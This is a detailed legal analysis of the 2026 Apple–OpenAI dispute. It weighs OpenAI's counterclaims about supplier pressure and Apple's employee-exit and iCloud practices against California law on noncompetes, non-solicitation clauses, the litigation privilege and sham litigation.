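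Under those precedents, the loss of one supplier is unlikely to be enough to make the pressure unlawful. If ten factories of equal size could build OpenAI's speaker and Apple's threats closed off one, OpenAI would lose access to 10% of the supply. OpenAI would have a much stronger case if only two factories could make an essential part and Apple had closed off both. The coverage does not show how many alternatives OpenAI has.

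OpenAI could also focus on the devices themselves. Apple is strongest in smartphones, and the US Justice Department alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that Apple has more than 65% of the US smartphone market by revenue. That share might matter even in a case about a smart speaker, because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) that a monopolist can break the law by suppressing a new technology that is not yet a real substitute for its product.

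This may be OpenAI's best antitrust theory, because OpenAI says its devices threaten Apple on Apple's "own turf". OpenAI would still have to show that the pressure on suppliers was capable of contributing significantly to Apple's hold on the smartphone market. A night shift and one dropped plan would be weak evidence of that.

California's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, has traditionally applied to agreements and not to a company acting alone. State courts have found an agreement even where one company coerced the other into complying, so a supplier's reluctance would not defeat the claim. OpenAI would usually still have to prove harm to competition.

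OpenAI may not be able to avoid that burden by leaving antitrust out of the case. If it uses section 16600 to show that Apple's conduct was independently wrongful, the court would have to apply the rule of reason under *Ixchel*, and OpenAI would need much of the same market evidence. A claim that Apple disrupted a fixed-term contract would not require that evidence.

### Apple's likely defences

Apple could argue that it was simply competing. Both companies need factory capacity, and Apple may offer a supplier more money or larger orders to get it. This defence is strong for work that was only planned, because Apple's commercial interest is enough there unless it used unlawful means. It is weak for a fixed-term contract, because a competitor's economic interest does not justify deliberately causing a breach, according to an earlier decision that Justice Liu quotes.

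Apple's need to protect its trade secrets is a better defense against a claim of interfering with a fixed-term contract. A court can excuse interference that protects an important interest by reasonable means. This might cover telling the supplier that allegedly copied Apple's metal finish not to use the finish for OpenAI, but it probably wouldn't cover telling the supplier to stop working with OpenAI altogether or asking about unrelated projects.

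Apple could argue that some of its contacts with suppliers were preparation for its lawsuit. California's litigation privilege protects many communications connected with a case, including some made before the case begins, and it can defeat an interference claim. The privilege could cover a letter asking a factory what it knew about the copied finish, but is unlikely to cover a purchasing manager's threat to cancel orders or a policy of keeping certain workers off Apple jobs.

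Сизов reports that Apple's statement about the counterclaims says the court has already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information. Such an order would be stronger than the voluntary promise Bloomberg described in October, and it would support Apple's claim that it had something to protect. It would also give Apple less reason to press suppliers itself afterward, because Apple could ask the judge to enforce the order.

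Causation may be Apple's most useful defence, because it applies to both kinds of interference. A supplier might have acted for ordinary business reasons, or because Apple's lawsuit had frightened it. If the lawsuit was the reason, OpenAI probably could not recover, since the litigation privilege generally also protects filing a lawsuit.

Under the standard jury instructions, OpenAI has to prove that Apple's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but not that it was the only cause. If a factory was short of space but would have kept OpenAI as a customer without the threat, OpenAI could still win.

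OpenAI would need good evidence of the threat, however. A judge might let it use a supplier's statement from the time to show why the supplier left, but hearsay rules would normally stop it from using the same statement to prove that Apple had threatened anyone. For that, OpenAI would need a document from Apple or a witness who received the threat.

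## What does OpenAI say Apple did to employees who leave?

OpenAI says that Apple obstructs its access to both engineers and factories. It says Apple encourages employees to mix their work with their personal devices and accounts, gives them no orderly way to separate the two when they resign, and keeps looking at those accounts after they leave. If Apple files turn up there, Apple can accuse the former employee and the new employer of theft. OpenAI says Apple wants to intimidate other employees who might leave. Apple replies that it sued because material was taken deliberately.

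OpenAI's lawyers open the counterclaims with this accusation. They compare Apple to the Hotel California, which guests in the Eagles' song can never leave, and say it uses "trapdoors Apple created through its own policies and products", according to Shultz (2026), in *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*.

### How the alleged trap works

OpenAI alleges that Apple sets the trap while employees still work there. It says Apple "encourages and incentivizes" them to keep work files in their personal accounts on iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and to discuss Apple business through their personal iMessage accounts. Shultz quotes the passage but does not say what the incentive is.

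iCloud can copy files and messages to every device that uses the same account. An engineer who signs in to a work laptop with a personal account may find family messages on a machine Apple owns, and a circuit drawing on the computer at home, without ever having decided to copy either.

An Apple employee had made a similar complaint before the two companies were in court, so OpenAI's lawyers did not invent it for this case. In December 2024 Amar Bhakta, who worked in digital advertising at Apple, sued the company in a California state court, alleging that its rules pushed staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work and let Apple monitor them. Apple rejected the claims, and the lawsuit doesn't prove OpenAI's account.

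According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, OpenAI says Apple prevents employees who resign from separating their work and personal accounts in an orderly way. Handing back a laptop does not remove Apple's files from iCloud. An employee who keeps those files has Apple's confidential information, but deleting them in a hurry may look like destroying evidence. The obvious solution would be for Apple and the employee to go through the account together and record what they removed.

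Apple seems to have some exit procedures. According to Forlini (2026), in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*, Apple says that Liu did not respond to its requests for an exit interview, and that Tan, before leaving, obtained a document describing its security procedures for departing employees. OpenAI would have to show that these procedures ignore personal accounts or do not work.

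OpenAI also says that Apple continues to access former employees' personal devices and accounts, which lets it "monitor and ensnare" people who join competitors. This is the most serious and the vaguest part of the accusation. It could mean that Apple uses its control of iCloud to open former employees' accounts, which would alarm Apple's customers as well as its staff. It could also mean that Apple reads personal messages that ended up on a laptop it owns. The press has not reported any example of Apple opening an account through its own servers.

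Finally, OpenAI says Apple can accuse "virtually any departing employee" and the new employer of stealing secrets, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying Apple can do this "whenever Apple sees an opportunity to slow down a potential competitor".

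Most of this could happen without a plan. Apple has an ordinary reason to want its staff to use iCloud and iMessage, since it makes them, and many companies handle departures badly. Mixing work and personal files also puts Apple's own secrets at risk, and it would be strange for such a secretive company to do that on purpose. To show that Apple did this deliberately, OpenAI would need evidence that Apple understood the problem and left it unfixed because it was useful against departing employees, and the press has reported none.

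OpenAI can use the same facts in its defence without proving there was a plan. In its August motion to dismiss, it argued that Apple could not turn "the foreseeable consequences of its own systems and policies" into evidence of theft, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells the court Apple's trade-secret case is "a mess..."*. If Apple encouraged people to put files in personal accounts, the files' presence there is weak evidence that anyone stole them.

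### Which "employment restraints" does OpenAI mean?

OpenAI also accuses Apple of using "expansive employment restraints" to limit OpenAI's access to engineers. Bloomberg quoted the phrase from the filing, TechCrunch repeated it, and Tsai (2026), in *OpenAI Countersues Apple*, reproduced TechCrunch's passage. The phrase seems to refer to a contract, and Free Press Journal mentions "restrictive employment agreements" and EconoTimes "employee agreements", but none of these reports identifies a specific clause. Reuters describes only what Apple allegedly does with devices and accounts.

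The only contract the press names is Apple's Intellectual Property Agreement, which Apple accuses Tan and Liu of breaching. OpenAI may be criticizing its terms, but that is a guess, because the press does not quote the agreement. "Expansive" would be a fair word for it if it treated nearly everything an engineer learned at Apple as confidential, since the engineer could then hardly do similar work anywhere else.

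"Restraint" could mean several things, including a non-compete clause, which bars an engineer from joining a rival even if she leaves every file behind. California largely refuses to enforce these clauses, mainly because of section 16600. No outlet reports that Apple has one, and if Apple enforced one, it would be hard to explain how so many of its employees joined OpenAI.

A confidentiality duty lets an engineer join a new employer but not take the old employer's drawings. Hardware companies routinely impose this duty. If OpenAI attacked confidentiality duties in general, it would weaken its own complaint about the employee who returned to Apple, because that complaint depends on OpenAI's right to keep information secret.

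Poor exit practices do not stop an engineer from leaving, but she leaves with files she may not know she has. The threat of a lawsuit may lead even an innocent person to turn down an offer to avoid legal bills and a search of her phone. Yet a company that finds its secrets at a competitor is entitled to sue, and other employees will notice when it does.

Nearly all the facts reported so far concern exit practices and the threat of a lawsuit, so OpenAI's phrase seems to describe the effect of Apple's conduct more than the wording of any contract, unless the filing identifies a clause that reporters left out.

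### What do 400 departures show?

Apple said in July that OpenAI had hired about 400 former Apple employees, which suggested how much knowledge of Apple's products had gone with them. In November, OpenAI said that 400 people had so far left Apple to join it and that Apple wanted to intimidate others.

The figure is awkward for OpenAI because it shows that 400 Apple employees were able to join the company, but it leaves out anyone who wanted to leave Apple and stayed. If OpenAI made 450 offers to Apple employees and 400 accepted, Apple can't have been much of an obstacle. If OpenAI made 2,000 offers and hundreds of engineers said they were afraid of being sued, 400 departures would fit its claim.

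OpenAI could give better evidence by comparing how often Apple employees accepted its offers before and after Apple sued on 10 July. Its total of former Apple employees was about 400 in July and still 400 in late November. That might suggest the moves had stopped, but both numbers are round, and OpenAI may have repeated Apple's figure. The total also doesn't separate hardware engineers from other staff, or people who went straight to OpenAI from those who worked elsewhere first, as Tan did at io Products.

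Apple has publicly accused only a small share of the employees who left. It sued two and said in August that it suspected at least 11 more, for a total of at least 13, or about 3% of 400. However, Apple also described the problem as "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360.

OpenAI claims that Apple could accuse nearly anyone, which is harder to disprove. A few lawsuits may be enough to deter people, particularly when one defendant is a former vice president. Emails that OpenAI published with its open letter of 3 August, *Apple is getting this wrong*, show that Apple's outside lawyer also wrote to a former employee in February about keeping Apple information. The man telephoned promptly and offered to cooperate, and Apple did not name him as a defendant in July. Apple could call the letter a fair warning that avoided a lawsuit, but it may still have frightened him.

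The same lawyer had also written to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang. He then sent Chang a message meant for the former employee, thanking him for a phone call that Chang had never made. Chang asked Apple's in-house lawyers whether he represented Apple, and they confirmed it. Apple later complained in its lawsuit that OpenAI had not responded in February. OpenAI says Apple never raised its specific allegations at the time and then said nothing for five months. The delay fits OpenAI's claim that Apple timed its lawsuit deliberately, but Apple may have spent those months investigating.

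Apple, in turn, alleges that Tan told recruits not to tell Apple they were going to OpenAI, "so they can stay at Apple as long as they can". Apple sees this as a way to keep gathering its secrets. Recruits might also have kept quiet because they feared how Apple would react. Whatever the reason, hiding a new job makes an orderly exit harder and gives Apple more reason to check whether the person took anything.

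### The case of Chang Liu

Liu's departure is the best test of OpenAI's account because both sides have disclosed so much about it. His last day at Apple was 22 January 2026. Apple says he discovered in early February that the company laptop he had kept could still open Apple's files, according to The News International's *3 things former engineer 'took' From Apple, per OpenAI lawsuit* (2026). Apple blames the access on a "rare, previously unknown authentication bug".

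The colleague Liu told about the access was Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, who still worked at Apple. Apple alleges that Peng gave him confidential information, that he told her which Apple material to study for her OpenAI interview, and that he later helped her copy files without alerting Apple's security team. She joined OpenAI about four months after he did, and Apple did not sue her.

OpenAI points to the former colleagues who asked Liu for help. It also says that "residual access" is common because Apple fails to manage its systems properly when people leave, so former employees can still reach Apple files that they do not want or even know about.

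The messages OpenAI published show a messy departure. Around Liu's last day, a colleague who also seems to have been processing Liu's exit was copying Liu's work files to a small drive and over AirDrop, Apple's wireless transfer system. On 26 January, California time, Liu told the colleague to keep Liu's iCloud account connected if the copying was not finished, but suggested signing out of iMessage because "my new company stuff" might appear on the laptop. The colleague promised not to look at anything else, and on 30 January signed out and declined to keep a copy.

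For eight days after Liu left Apple, an Apple employee had a laptop connected to Liu's personal account. This is very close to the situation OpenAI describes, and the separation was not orderly, since two people improvised it with a 64-gigabyte drive. But Liu knew about the connection and agreed to it, and the messages do not show Apple secretly using the account to watch him.

They also concern his personal iCloud account and questions from former colleagues, while Apple accuses him of using the laptop he had kept to download files from its network storage. A work file can stay in an iCloud account for years without the account's owner noticing, but it is much harder to download dozens of files by accident after leaving.

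Apple's evidence became stronger on 31 August, after forensic specialists examined the laptop. Apple says Liu downloaded a confidential circuit schematic two months after he left and loaded it into LTspice, a circuit-simulation program, for power-conversion work at OpenAI (Qureshi, 2026, *Apple Claims Former Employee Trained OpenAI Bot on Apple Secrets*). In one message Liu allegedly wrote, "my agent learned how to run LTspice". Apple also says Liu texted an OpenAI colleague instructions for destroying evidence when he learned of Apple's investigation into him.

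If Apple can prove this, requests for help from former colleagues will not explain it, because the simulation was for OpenAI. Careless exit procedures would explain why Liu had access to the schematic, but not why he used it. Liu and Tan broadly deny Apple's allegations, but the reports include no specific response about the simulation.

Apple's lawyers warned of "irreversible" harm from training AI on its secrets, but the quoted message does not show that such training took place. An AI agent can read a drawing and run a program without the drawing becoming part of the underlying model. That would happen only if OpenAI later trained the model on the session, and no outlet has reported evidence that it did.

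Apple blames a rare bug for Liu's access, while OpenAI says such access is a common result of poor management. Apple's access records could show how many other former employees were still able to open its files. Many such cases would be good evidence that Apple handles departures badly, but if Liu's was the only one, OpenAI's claim that this is "a common issue" would be wrong.

### Did Apple read Liu's private messages?

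OpenAI, Tan and Liu say that Apple's lawsuit depended on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left Apple. Pritchard also says the counterclaims cover this, and describes it as Apple reading a former engineer's iMessages.

Apple reportedly says it can see only information on devices it issued. According to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026), Apple found the bug while investigating internal messages. Both versions could be true, because if Peng received a private message from Liu on an Apple-issued computer, Apple could have read it there without entering Liu's account.

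The laptop that stayed connected to Liu's iCloud account is a less likely source. According to OpenAI's evidence, the colleague signed out on 30 January, and Liu's message to Peng about the access apparently dates from early February. The laptop Liu kept is another possibility, particularly for his later messages to people at OpenAI. Apple would say it was entitled to examine its own computer. Liu could answer that owning it did not entitle Apple to read private conversations he had after leaving.

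Where Apple found each message therefore matters. Reading an employee's work computer is ordinary corporate monitoring, however unpleasant. If Apple instead used Liu's login to collect new messages from his account, that would strongly support OpenAI's claim that Apple keeps watching people who leave. Forensic records should show which it did.

### What does Apple answer?

Apple told CBS News that its case is about OpenAI employees deliberately taking and using its confidential information, "not about inadvertent retention of Apple information". The quotation comes from Inquisitr, which produces its stories with AI tools and credits the statement to CBS News. Apple had not replied when CBS News published an early version of its report on the afternoon of 27 November, so Apple probably sent the statement later that day. AFP quoted other parts of the same statement.

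The answer is convincing in Liu's case if the laptop evidence holds up. It does not address whether Apple encourages staff to use personal accounts, how it handles those accounts when people leave, or whether it reads them afterwards. Apple could be right about Liu and still treat other departing employees badly. Shultz takes much the same view. He would not be surprised if OpenAI's general premise were true, but its defence of Tan and Liu did not persuade him.

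Apple has also not always distinguished deliberately taking information from retaining it as clearly as its statement does. The subject line of its lawyer's February email to OpenAI referred to former employees "Retaining" confidential information. In August, Apple said the 11 additional people had kept or used its files, and someone can keep a file by accident. OpenAI can cite both as evidence that Apple accuses people over the kind of retention it now says the case is not about.

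Three days after OpenAI filed its counterclaims, Apple asked the court for permission to expand its complaint from 104 alleged trade secrets to at least 481. Apple now says that Tan copied his entire work MacBook to a personal one in January 2024, less than two weeks before he left, according to *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* (Faisal, 2026). The copy allegedly included tens of thousands of confidential files and his whole work email account. Tan had sworn in August that he took "diligent steps" to remove Apple's information from his devices, a statement Apple calls "plainly false".

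Copying a whole computer is deliberate, but it does not show which files the person wanted. Someone with family photos on a work laptop might copy everything to save them, and OpenAI blames Apple for this kind of mixing of personal and work files. Apple says that Tan also tried to hide what he had done, which would be much harder to explain innocently.

Apple may have been able to see far less of Tan's personal devices than OpenAI's description of the trap suggests. Tan had been gone for more than two years when Apple sued him, yet press accounts of the July complaint do not mention the copied MacBook. Apple added that claim after months of court-ordered evidence gathering. It may have learned of the copy only through that process, or it may have known earlier and said nothing.

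## Does California law forbid what Apple is said to have done to employees?

California law forbids some of what Apple is said to have done. Apple cannot use a contract to stop an engineer from joining OpenAI, and it probably cannot stop her from recruiting her former colleagues. But no press report describes an Apple contract that bans anyone from joining a rival. The law does not clearly forbid careless exit procedures, and it strongly protects Apple's right to sue. The prospect of a lawsuit may frighten employees most.

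### What section 16600 forbids

Most states enforce an employee's promise not to compete if its length and territory are reasonable, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). In California, section 16600 voids the promise even if it is reasonable. The exceptions are mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership, so they would not cover an ordinary engineer.

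The leading case is *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards was a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in Los Angeles. His contract allowed him to join another firm but barred him for 18 months from doing the same kind of work for clients he had recently served. When Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, HSBC bought part of its tax practice and offered Edwards a job. To take it, he had to give up claims against Andersen, which would in return release him from the restriction. He refused, lost the job and sued Andersen.

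Andersen argued that the clause was narrow and left Edwards plenty of other clients. Federal judges in the Ninth Circuit had accepted that argument in earlier cases, but the California Supreme Court rejected it and held the clause void. Edwards had not raised two questions that matter in OpenAI's case, so the court left them open: whether an employer may restrict competition to protect trade secrets, and whether it may stop someone who leaves from recruiting its staff.

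The state legislature strengthened the law from January 2024. It wrote the *Edwards* rule into section 16600, so that an employment noncompete is void "no matter how narrowly tailored", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*. It also added two sections that can make an employer liable for a void clause. Before that, an employer that included one in a contract often risked little more than being unable to enforce it.

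Under section 16600.1, an employer breaks the law by putting a noncompete in a worker's contract or making a worker sign one, unless an exception applies. Employers also had to tell affected staff by 14 February 2024 that existing noncompetes were void, according to CalChamber's *Noncompetition Agreements Generally Prohibited*. This duty also covered former employees who had worked for the company after 1 January 2022. A violation counts as unfair competition, and public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each one, according to the legal-software company Vaquill.

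Section 16600.5 is broader in that it covers any contract void under the same chapter of the code, not only noncompetes. An employer may not sign such a contract with an employee or try to enforce it, wherever the employee signed. Mills and McLachlan (2023) explain that the legislature was targeting employers outside California. For Apple, that part of the law would matter mostly for engineers it employs elsewhere, such as in Texas.

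Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* allows employees, former employees and prospective employees to sue, but does not mention competing employers. Those who sue can seek damages or a court order, and can recover legal fees if they win.

No press account says that OpenAI invokes section 16600 or either addition to it. The Reuters report on the counterclaims and Bloomberg's account, as Free Press Journal relays it, describe Apple's employment practices without naming a statute. OpenAI may well rely on section 16600 anyway, since it is the usual basis for challenging an employment restriction in California.

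### The one-year ban on recruiting colleagues

AFP identifies one contract term that OpenAI is challenging, a non-solicitation clause. For a year, it bars people who have left Apple for OpenAI from trying to recruit their former colleagues. It does not stop them from starting at OpenAI the day they leave Apple.

California courts used to allow such clauses. In *Loral v. Moyes* (1985), an appeals court upheld an executive's promise not to raid his former company's staff. It reasoned that the staff could still apply to his new employer, and that he had only agreed not to approach them first.

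In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare* (2018), another appeals court questioned whether *Loral* was still good law after *Edwards*. AMN, which supplies travelling nurses to hospitals, had barred its recruiters from soliciting its employees for at least a year after the recruiters left. Those employees included the nurses, so recruiters who joined Aya, a competitor, could not do their normal job of recruiting them. The court held the clause void.

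Apple could argue that *AMN* was about professional recruiters, and that a circuit designer can work without hiring anyone. The argument is weaker for a manager such as Tan, because building a team is part of the job.

OpenAI has a reason to expect Judge Davila to be sympathetic on this point. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a dispute between self-driving car companies, he followed *AMN* and held an employee non-solicitation clause void under section 16600, even though Huang was an engineer and executive, not a professional recruiter. Davila also ordered the defendants not to use WeRide's trade secrets, so a ruling against Apple's clause would not stop him from ruling for Apple on the stolen files.

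Even if the clause is void, it may not have harmed OpenAI much. The reports do not show Apple suing anyone for breaking it, and OpenAI still hired about 400 people from Apple. If the one-year period starts when an employee leaves, Tan's ended in early 2025, before OpenAI bought io Products. Liu's would end in January 2027. He allegedly told a colleague which Apple material to study for her OpenAI interview, but helping someone who has already decided to apply is different from persuading her to leave.

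OpenAI would have a better claim if it could show that the clause had changed how it hired. For example, it could show that it told former Apple managers not to contact engineers they knew and paid outside recruiters to find them instead. The press has not reported any such cost.

### Can a confidentiality agreement work as a noncompete?

A contract can restrain someone's career even if it never mentions competitors. *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020) is the case OpenAI would most want to use. Richard Brown had worked for TGS, a firm that traded securities using statistical methods. Its confidentiality terms covered practically any information usable in or related to its business. An arbitrator enforced them against Brown, but the California Court of Appeal overturned the award. The court treated the terms as a de facto noncompete because they were so broad that they would have permanently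 kept him out of securities trading.

Apple's agreement may be open to the same criticism. In 2023 the chip company Rivos said that Apple's Intellectual Property Agreement covered anything "learned" at work, whether or not it was a trade secret, according to *Apple tries to 'thwart emerging startups through anticompetitive measures'* (Nayak, 2023). Rivos called the terms "expansive". OpenAI uses the same word in a phrase reproduced by Tsai, "expansive employment restraints". OpenAI may therefore be attacking the same agreement, although Apple could have changed it since 2023.

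A duty to keep everything learned on the job confidential, if read literally, would make it hard for an engineer to work in the same field. She learns the dimensions of the next iPhone, but also how to spot a battery that will overheat and which tests are a waste of time. Apple can protect the dimensions, but if its contract also treats her general skill as confidential, it resembles the one in *Brown*.

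The comparison depends on the agreement's wording, which coverage of this case has not published in full. Rivos was attacking the agreement, so its summary may have left out exceptions for general knowledge or public information. Courts also consider a clause's practical effect. Under TGS's reading, Brown would have been banned from his field for life, while hundreds of former Apple employees appear to be working at OpenAI.

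Winning this argument would not defeat Apple's main case either. Section 16600 voids a contract only to the extent that it restrains someone, so a judge could refuse to enforce the excessive part and leave the rest. Apple's claims against OpenAI also rest on trade-secret law, not on the employees' contracts, and a void contract would not give Liu permission to download circuit schematics. Lowenstein Sandler points out that under federal law, acquiring a secret by improper means is enough for liability, even if nobody used it.

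California employers cannot rely on noncompetes, so they depend more on access controls, clear policies on personal devices and documented exit procedures, according to Hines (2026) in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*. OpenAI says Apple handles these badly.

### Are bad exit practices illegal?

Section 16600 applies to contracts, so bad exit practices are difficult to fit into it. If Apple fails to help an engineer remove work files from her iCloud account, there may be no agreement for a judge to declare void, and she can still start at OpenAI right away with the files in her account.

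OpenAI could try to argue that the practice and Apple's agreement with staff together penalise people for leaving. Suppose the agreement required staff to return every Apple file, Apple's policies encouraged them to keep files in personal accounts, and Apple then refused to help them comply. Almost everyone who left would be in breach, and Apple could choose whom to pursue.

That would extend *Brown*, in which the problem was the wording of the contract itself. Apple could reply that its rule applies equally to someone who retires, goes back to university or joins OpenAI. OpenAI would have a stronger answer if Apple's records showed that it ignored files kept by retirees but pursued people who joined competitors.

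If Apple opened former employees' accounts without permission, privacy and computer-access laws would be a more natural basis for a claim than section 16600. Those former employees would also have a better claim than OpenAI.

Section 16600 may be more relevant to the factories, where Apple allegedly tries to keep people who have worked on OpenAI products off Apple work. Since 2024, the section has stated that the person restrained need not be a party to the contract. If Apple's supply agreements required this exclusion, OpenAI could argue that they restrained workers who had never signed them. Apple would answer that the workers kept their jobs and lost only an assignment. A court might also apply the more lenient test from *Ixchel*, because the contract would be between two businesses.

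### Knowing secrets is different from taking them

An employer without a noncompete can sometimes get a similar result through trade-secret law. In some states, it can argue that a former employee cannot do her new job without using its secrets, even unintentionally. A court that agrees may bar her from the job for a time. Lawyers call this the inevitable disclosure doctrine.

In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court rejected the lock maker Schlage's argument that a former executive would inevitably use what he knew about its prices and plans in his new job. Douglas Whyte had been Schlage's vice president of sales and handled its business with Home Depot. He left for Kwikset, a close competitor that also sold to Home Depot. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete.

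The court held that accepting this argument would give Schlage a noncompete that Whyte had never agreed to. An employer in California therefore has to show that someone has taken or used its secrets, or is threatening to. An injunction under the federal law Apple is using cannot stop a person from taking a job. It can set conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just because of what the person knows.

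This protects most of the 400. Apple cannot stop an engineer from designing speakers at OpenAI just because she spent ten years designing them at Apple, no matter how many others also moved. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that even "coaching" Apple employees on how to leave is not illegal in California and may be good business practice, according to Stanford Law School's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope*.

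*Whyte* is less useful to Liu and Tan, because Apple says they took particular files. It is also mainly a defence. OpenAI could use it to resist an order that kept engineers off a project, but Apple has not reportedly asked the court to bar anyone from working at OpenAI. Even if Apple asked for too broad an injunction, that alone would not entitle OpenAI to damages.

### Can OpenAI sue over restrictions on its recruits?

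OpenAI can probably ask a court to declare the restrictions void, even though its recruits, not OpenAI, signed the contracts. The main authority is *Application Group v. Hunter Group* (1998). Hunter, a consulting firm in Maryland, barred its consultants from working for a competitor for a year after they left. Application Group, a California competitor, hired one of them, and Hunter sued in Maryland. Application Group sued in California and won a declaration that Hunter could not enforce such clauses against people whom California employers recruited to work in the state.

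The appeals court recognised that the new employer had its own interest. A company that cannot hire a consultant loses something whether or not she goes to court. The legislature later made a similar point in its findings for section 16600.5, which describe California's interest in protecting the freedom of people "whom California-based employers wish to employ" and call this freedom "paramount to competitive business interests", according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

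Courts have also let competitors take part in more recent cases. Aya, which hired AMN's recruiters, was a party to the case in which the court struck down AMN's clause and barred AMN from enforcing it. The medical-device company St. Jude Medical was a party alongside two of its recruits in *Dowell v. Biosense Webster* (2009), where an appeals court held their former employer's restrictions void. In both cases the competitor was in much the same position as OpenAI.

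Those competitors won orders about clauses that clearly restricted people. OpenAI might get a declaration that the one-year recruiting ban is void and an order barring Apple from enforcing it. That would help OpenAI hire, but would not compensate it for engineers who never came. OpenAI would need another legal basis for damages, because the right to sue under section 16600.5 belongs to workers. A former Apple employee could sue under that section, and OpenAI could pay for her lawyer, but she would receive any damages.

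OpenAI would also need a real dispute over the clause. A threat to enforce the ban against one of its managers would be enough. If Apple told the court it would not enforce the ban against anyone at OpenAI, Davila might decide there was nothing left to rule on.

### Apple's earlier fight with Rivos

The closest precedent is Apple's 2022 case against Rivos, a start-up that had hired dozens of Apple's chip engineers. The case was before the same judge in the same San Jose court. Apple said that departing employees had taken gigabytes of chip designs using USB drives, AirDrop, cloud accounts and, in one case, a Time Machine backup, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple chip secrets case*.

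In August 2023, Davila dismissed Apple's trade-secret claims against Rivos but allowed Apple to revise them. The following month, Rivos and six former Apple employees countersued, asking the court to rule that Apple's non-disclosure and non-solicitation terms were too broad to enforce. Rivos said Apple was "hoping to frighten and send a message" to employees who might leave, Nayak reported. It also said Apple had already used this "playbook" against Gerard Williams, a former Apple chip architect who co-founded the start-up Nuvia. Apple sued Williams in 2019 and dropped the case in April 2023.

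The countersuit also included the iCloud complaint. Rivos said that Apple let employees store work documents in their iCloud and iMessage accounts but did not inspect those accounts when they left. OpenAI goes further, saying that Apple encourages the practice and keeps accessing the accounts afterwards. Both companies say that Apple does not clean up properly when people leave, but their complaints differ on whether Apple looks at the accounts.

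This history helps OpenAI because it shows that Apple has known since September 2023, at the latest, that a competitor considered its iCloud practice a trap for people who leave. Tan left Apple a few months later, and Liu more than two years later. If Apple changed nothing in that time, OpenAI can argue that Apple accepted the confusion, or even found it useful. Apple could answer that a complaint from a company it was suing did not prove there was a problem. It may also have changed its procedures without announcing it.

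JURIST reports that Apple and Rivos settled in 2024, apparently before Davila had ruled on the counterclaims. The case therefore left open whether Apple's employment agreement was lawful, and it gave OpenAI no legal victory to cite. The settlement provided for a forensic examination of Rivos's systems and the removal of Apple information, which is close to the inspection Apple has sought from OpenAI.

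Davila's 2023 ruling is useful to OpenAI in a different way, because it suggests that he does not assume a company is responsible for theft merely because its new employees may have kept files. But he allowed Apple to try again, and Apple now has evidence from months of court-ordered disclosure. OpenAI has also withdrawn its motion for a similar ruling.

### Can a lawsuit be an illegal restraint?

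Much of the intimidation OpenAI describes consists of Apple suing people or threatening to sue them. That is a serious problem for OpenAI's claims, because California and federal law both protect the right to go to court, even for a company that sues to hurt a competitor.

California's litigation privilege, in section 47(b) of the Civil Code, protects even malicious statements if they further a lawsuit and have some logical connection to it. It bars almost every kind of civil claim over such statements. The exception is malicious prosecution, a suit over an earlier case brought with malice and without reasonable grounds. OpenAI cannot bring that claim now because it would first have to win the case Apple brought against it.

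The privilege probably covers the warnings Apple sent after it sued, because collecting evidence for a pending case is a normal part of litigation. By 17 July, a week after filing its complaint, Apple had sent legal letters to dozens of former employees now at OpenAI, seeking evidence for the case, according to iClarified's *Apple Sends Legal Warnings to Dozens of Former Employees Now at OpenAI* (2026). The letters do support OpenAI's account of the facts. Apple had named only two employees as defendants, but many more learned that its lawyers were interested in them, and colleagues still at Apple may have heard about it.

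The privilege is slightly less likely to protect the emails Apple's lawyer sent in February. Before a case begins, it applies only if the sender is seriously considering a lawsuit in good faith. OpenAI could point to the five months of silence that followed as a sign that Apple was not. Apple could say it was investigating, and a lawyer's letter about confidential files usually looks like a step towards a lawsuit.

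The privilege protects what people say, but not everything they do to prepare a case. In *Kimmel v. Goland* (1990), residents of a mobile-home park secretly recorded telephone calls to gather evidence against its managers. The California Supreme Court held that the privilege did not protect the recording. Similarly, if Apple had entered a former employee's iCloud account to look for evidence, the privilege would not protect the entry, though Apple could still sue over what it found.

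The federal protection is the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which comes from the First Amendment right to petition the government, including the courts. It began in antitrust law, but the Ninth Circuit has applied it more widely, including to claims of interference under state law. In *Sosa v. DirecTV* (2006), the doctrine protected a satellite television company that had sent threatening letters to thousands of people it suspected of stealing its signal. Apple would cite that case to defend its own letters.

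The doctrine does not protect a sham lawsuit. The US Supreme Court defined such a lawsuit in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), which also involved a counterclaim. Columbia and other film studios had sued a hotel company that rented videodiscs to guests. The hotel company replied that the copyright suit was a sham meant to suppress competition. The studios lost the copyright case, but the hotel company also lost its counterclaim because the studios had reasonable grounds for suing.

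OpenAI would have to pass a two-part test. It would first have to show that Apple's suit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable company could expect to win it. The court would move to the second part only if OpenAI succeeded, and would then consider whether Apple was using the burden of the lawsuit itself, rather than any ruling it hoped to win, to damage OpenAI's business. Proof that Apple wanted to scare its engineers would not be enough if Apple had a reasonable case.

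Based on press reports, OpenAI would almost certainly fail the first part. Davila said in October that he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using Apple's information, which would be very hard to justify if the lawsuit were baseless. Apple also says it has forensic evidence that Liu used one of its schematics for OpenAI's work. Even if Liu has a good explanation, a reasonable company could sue over that.

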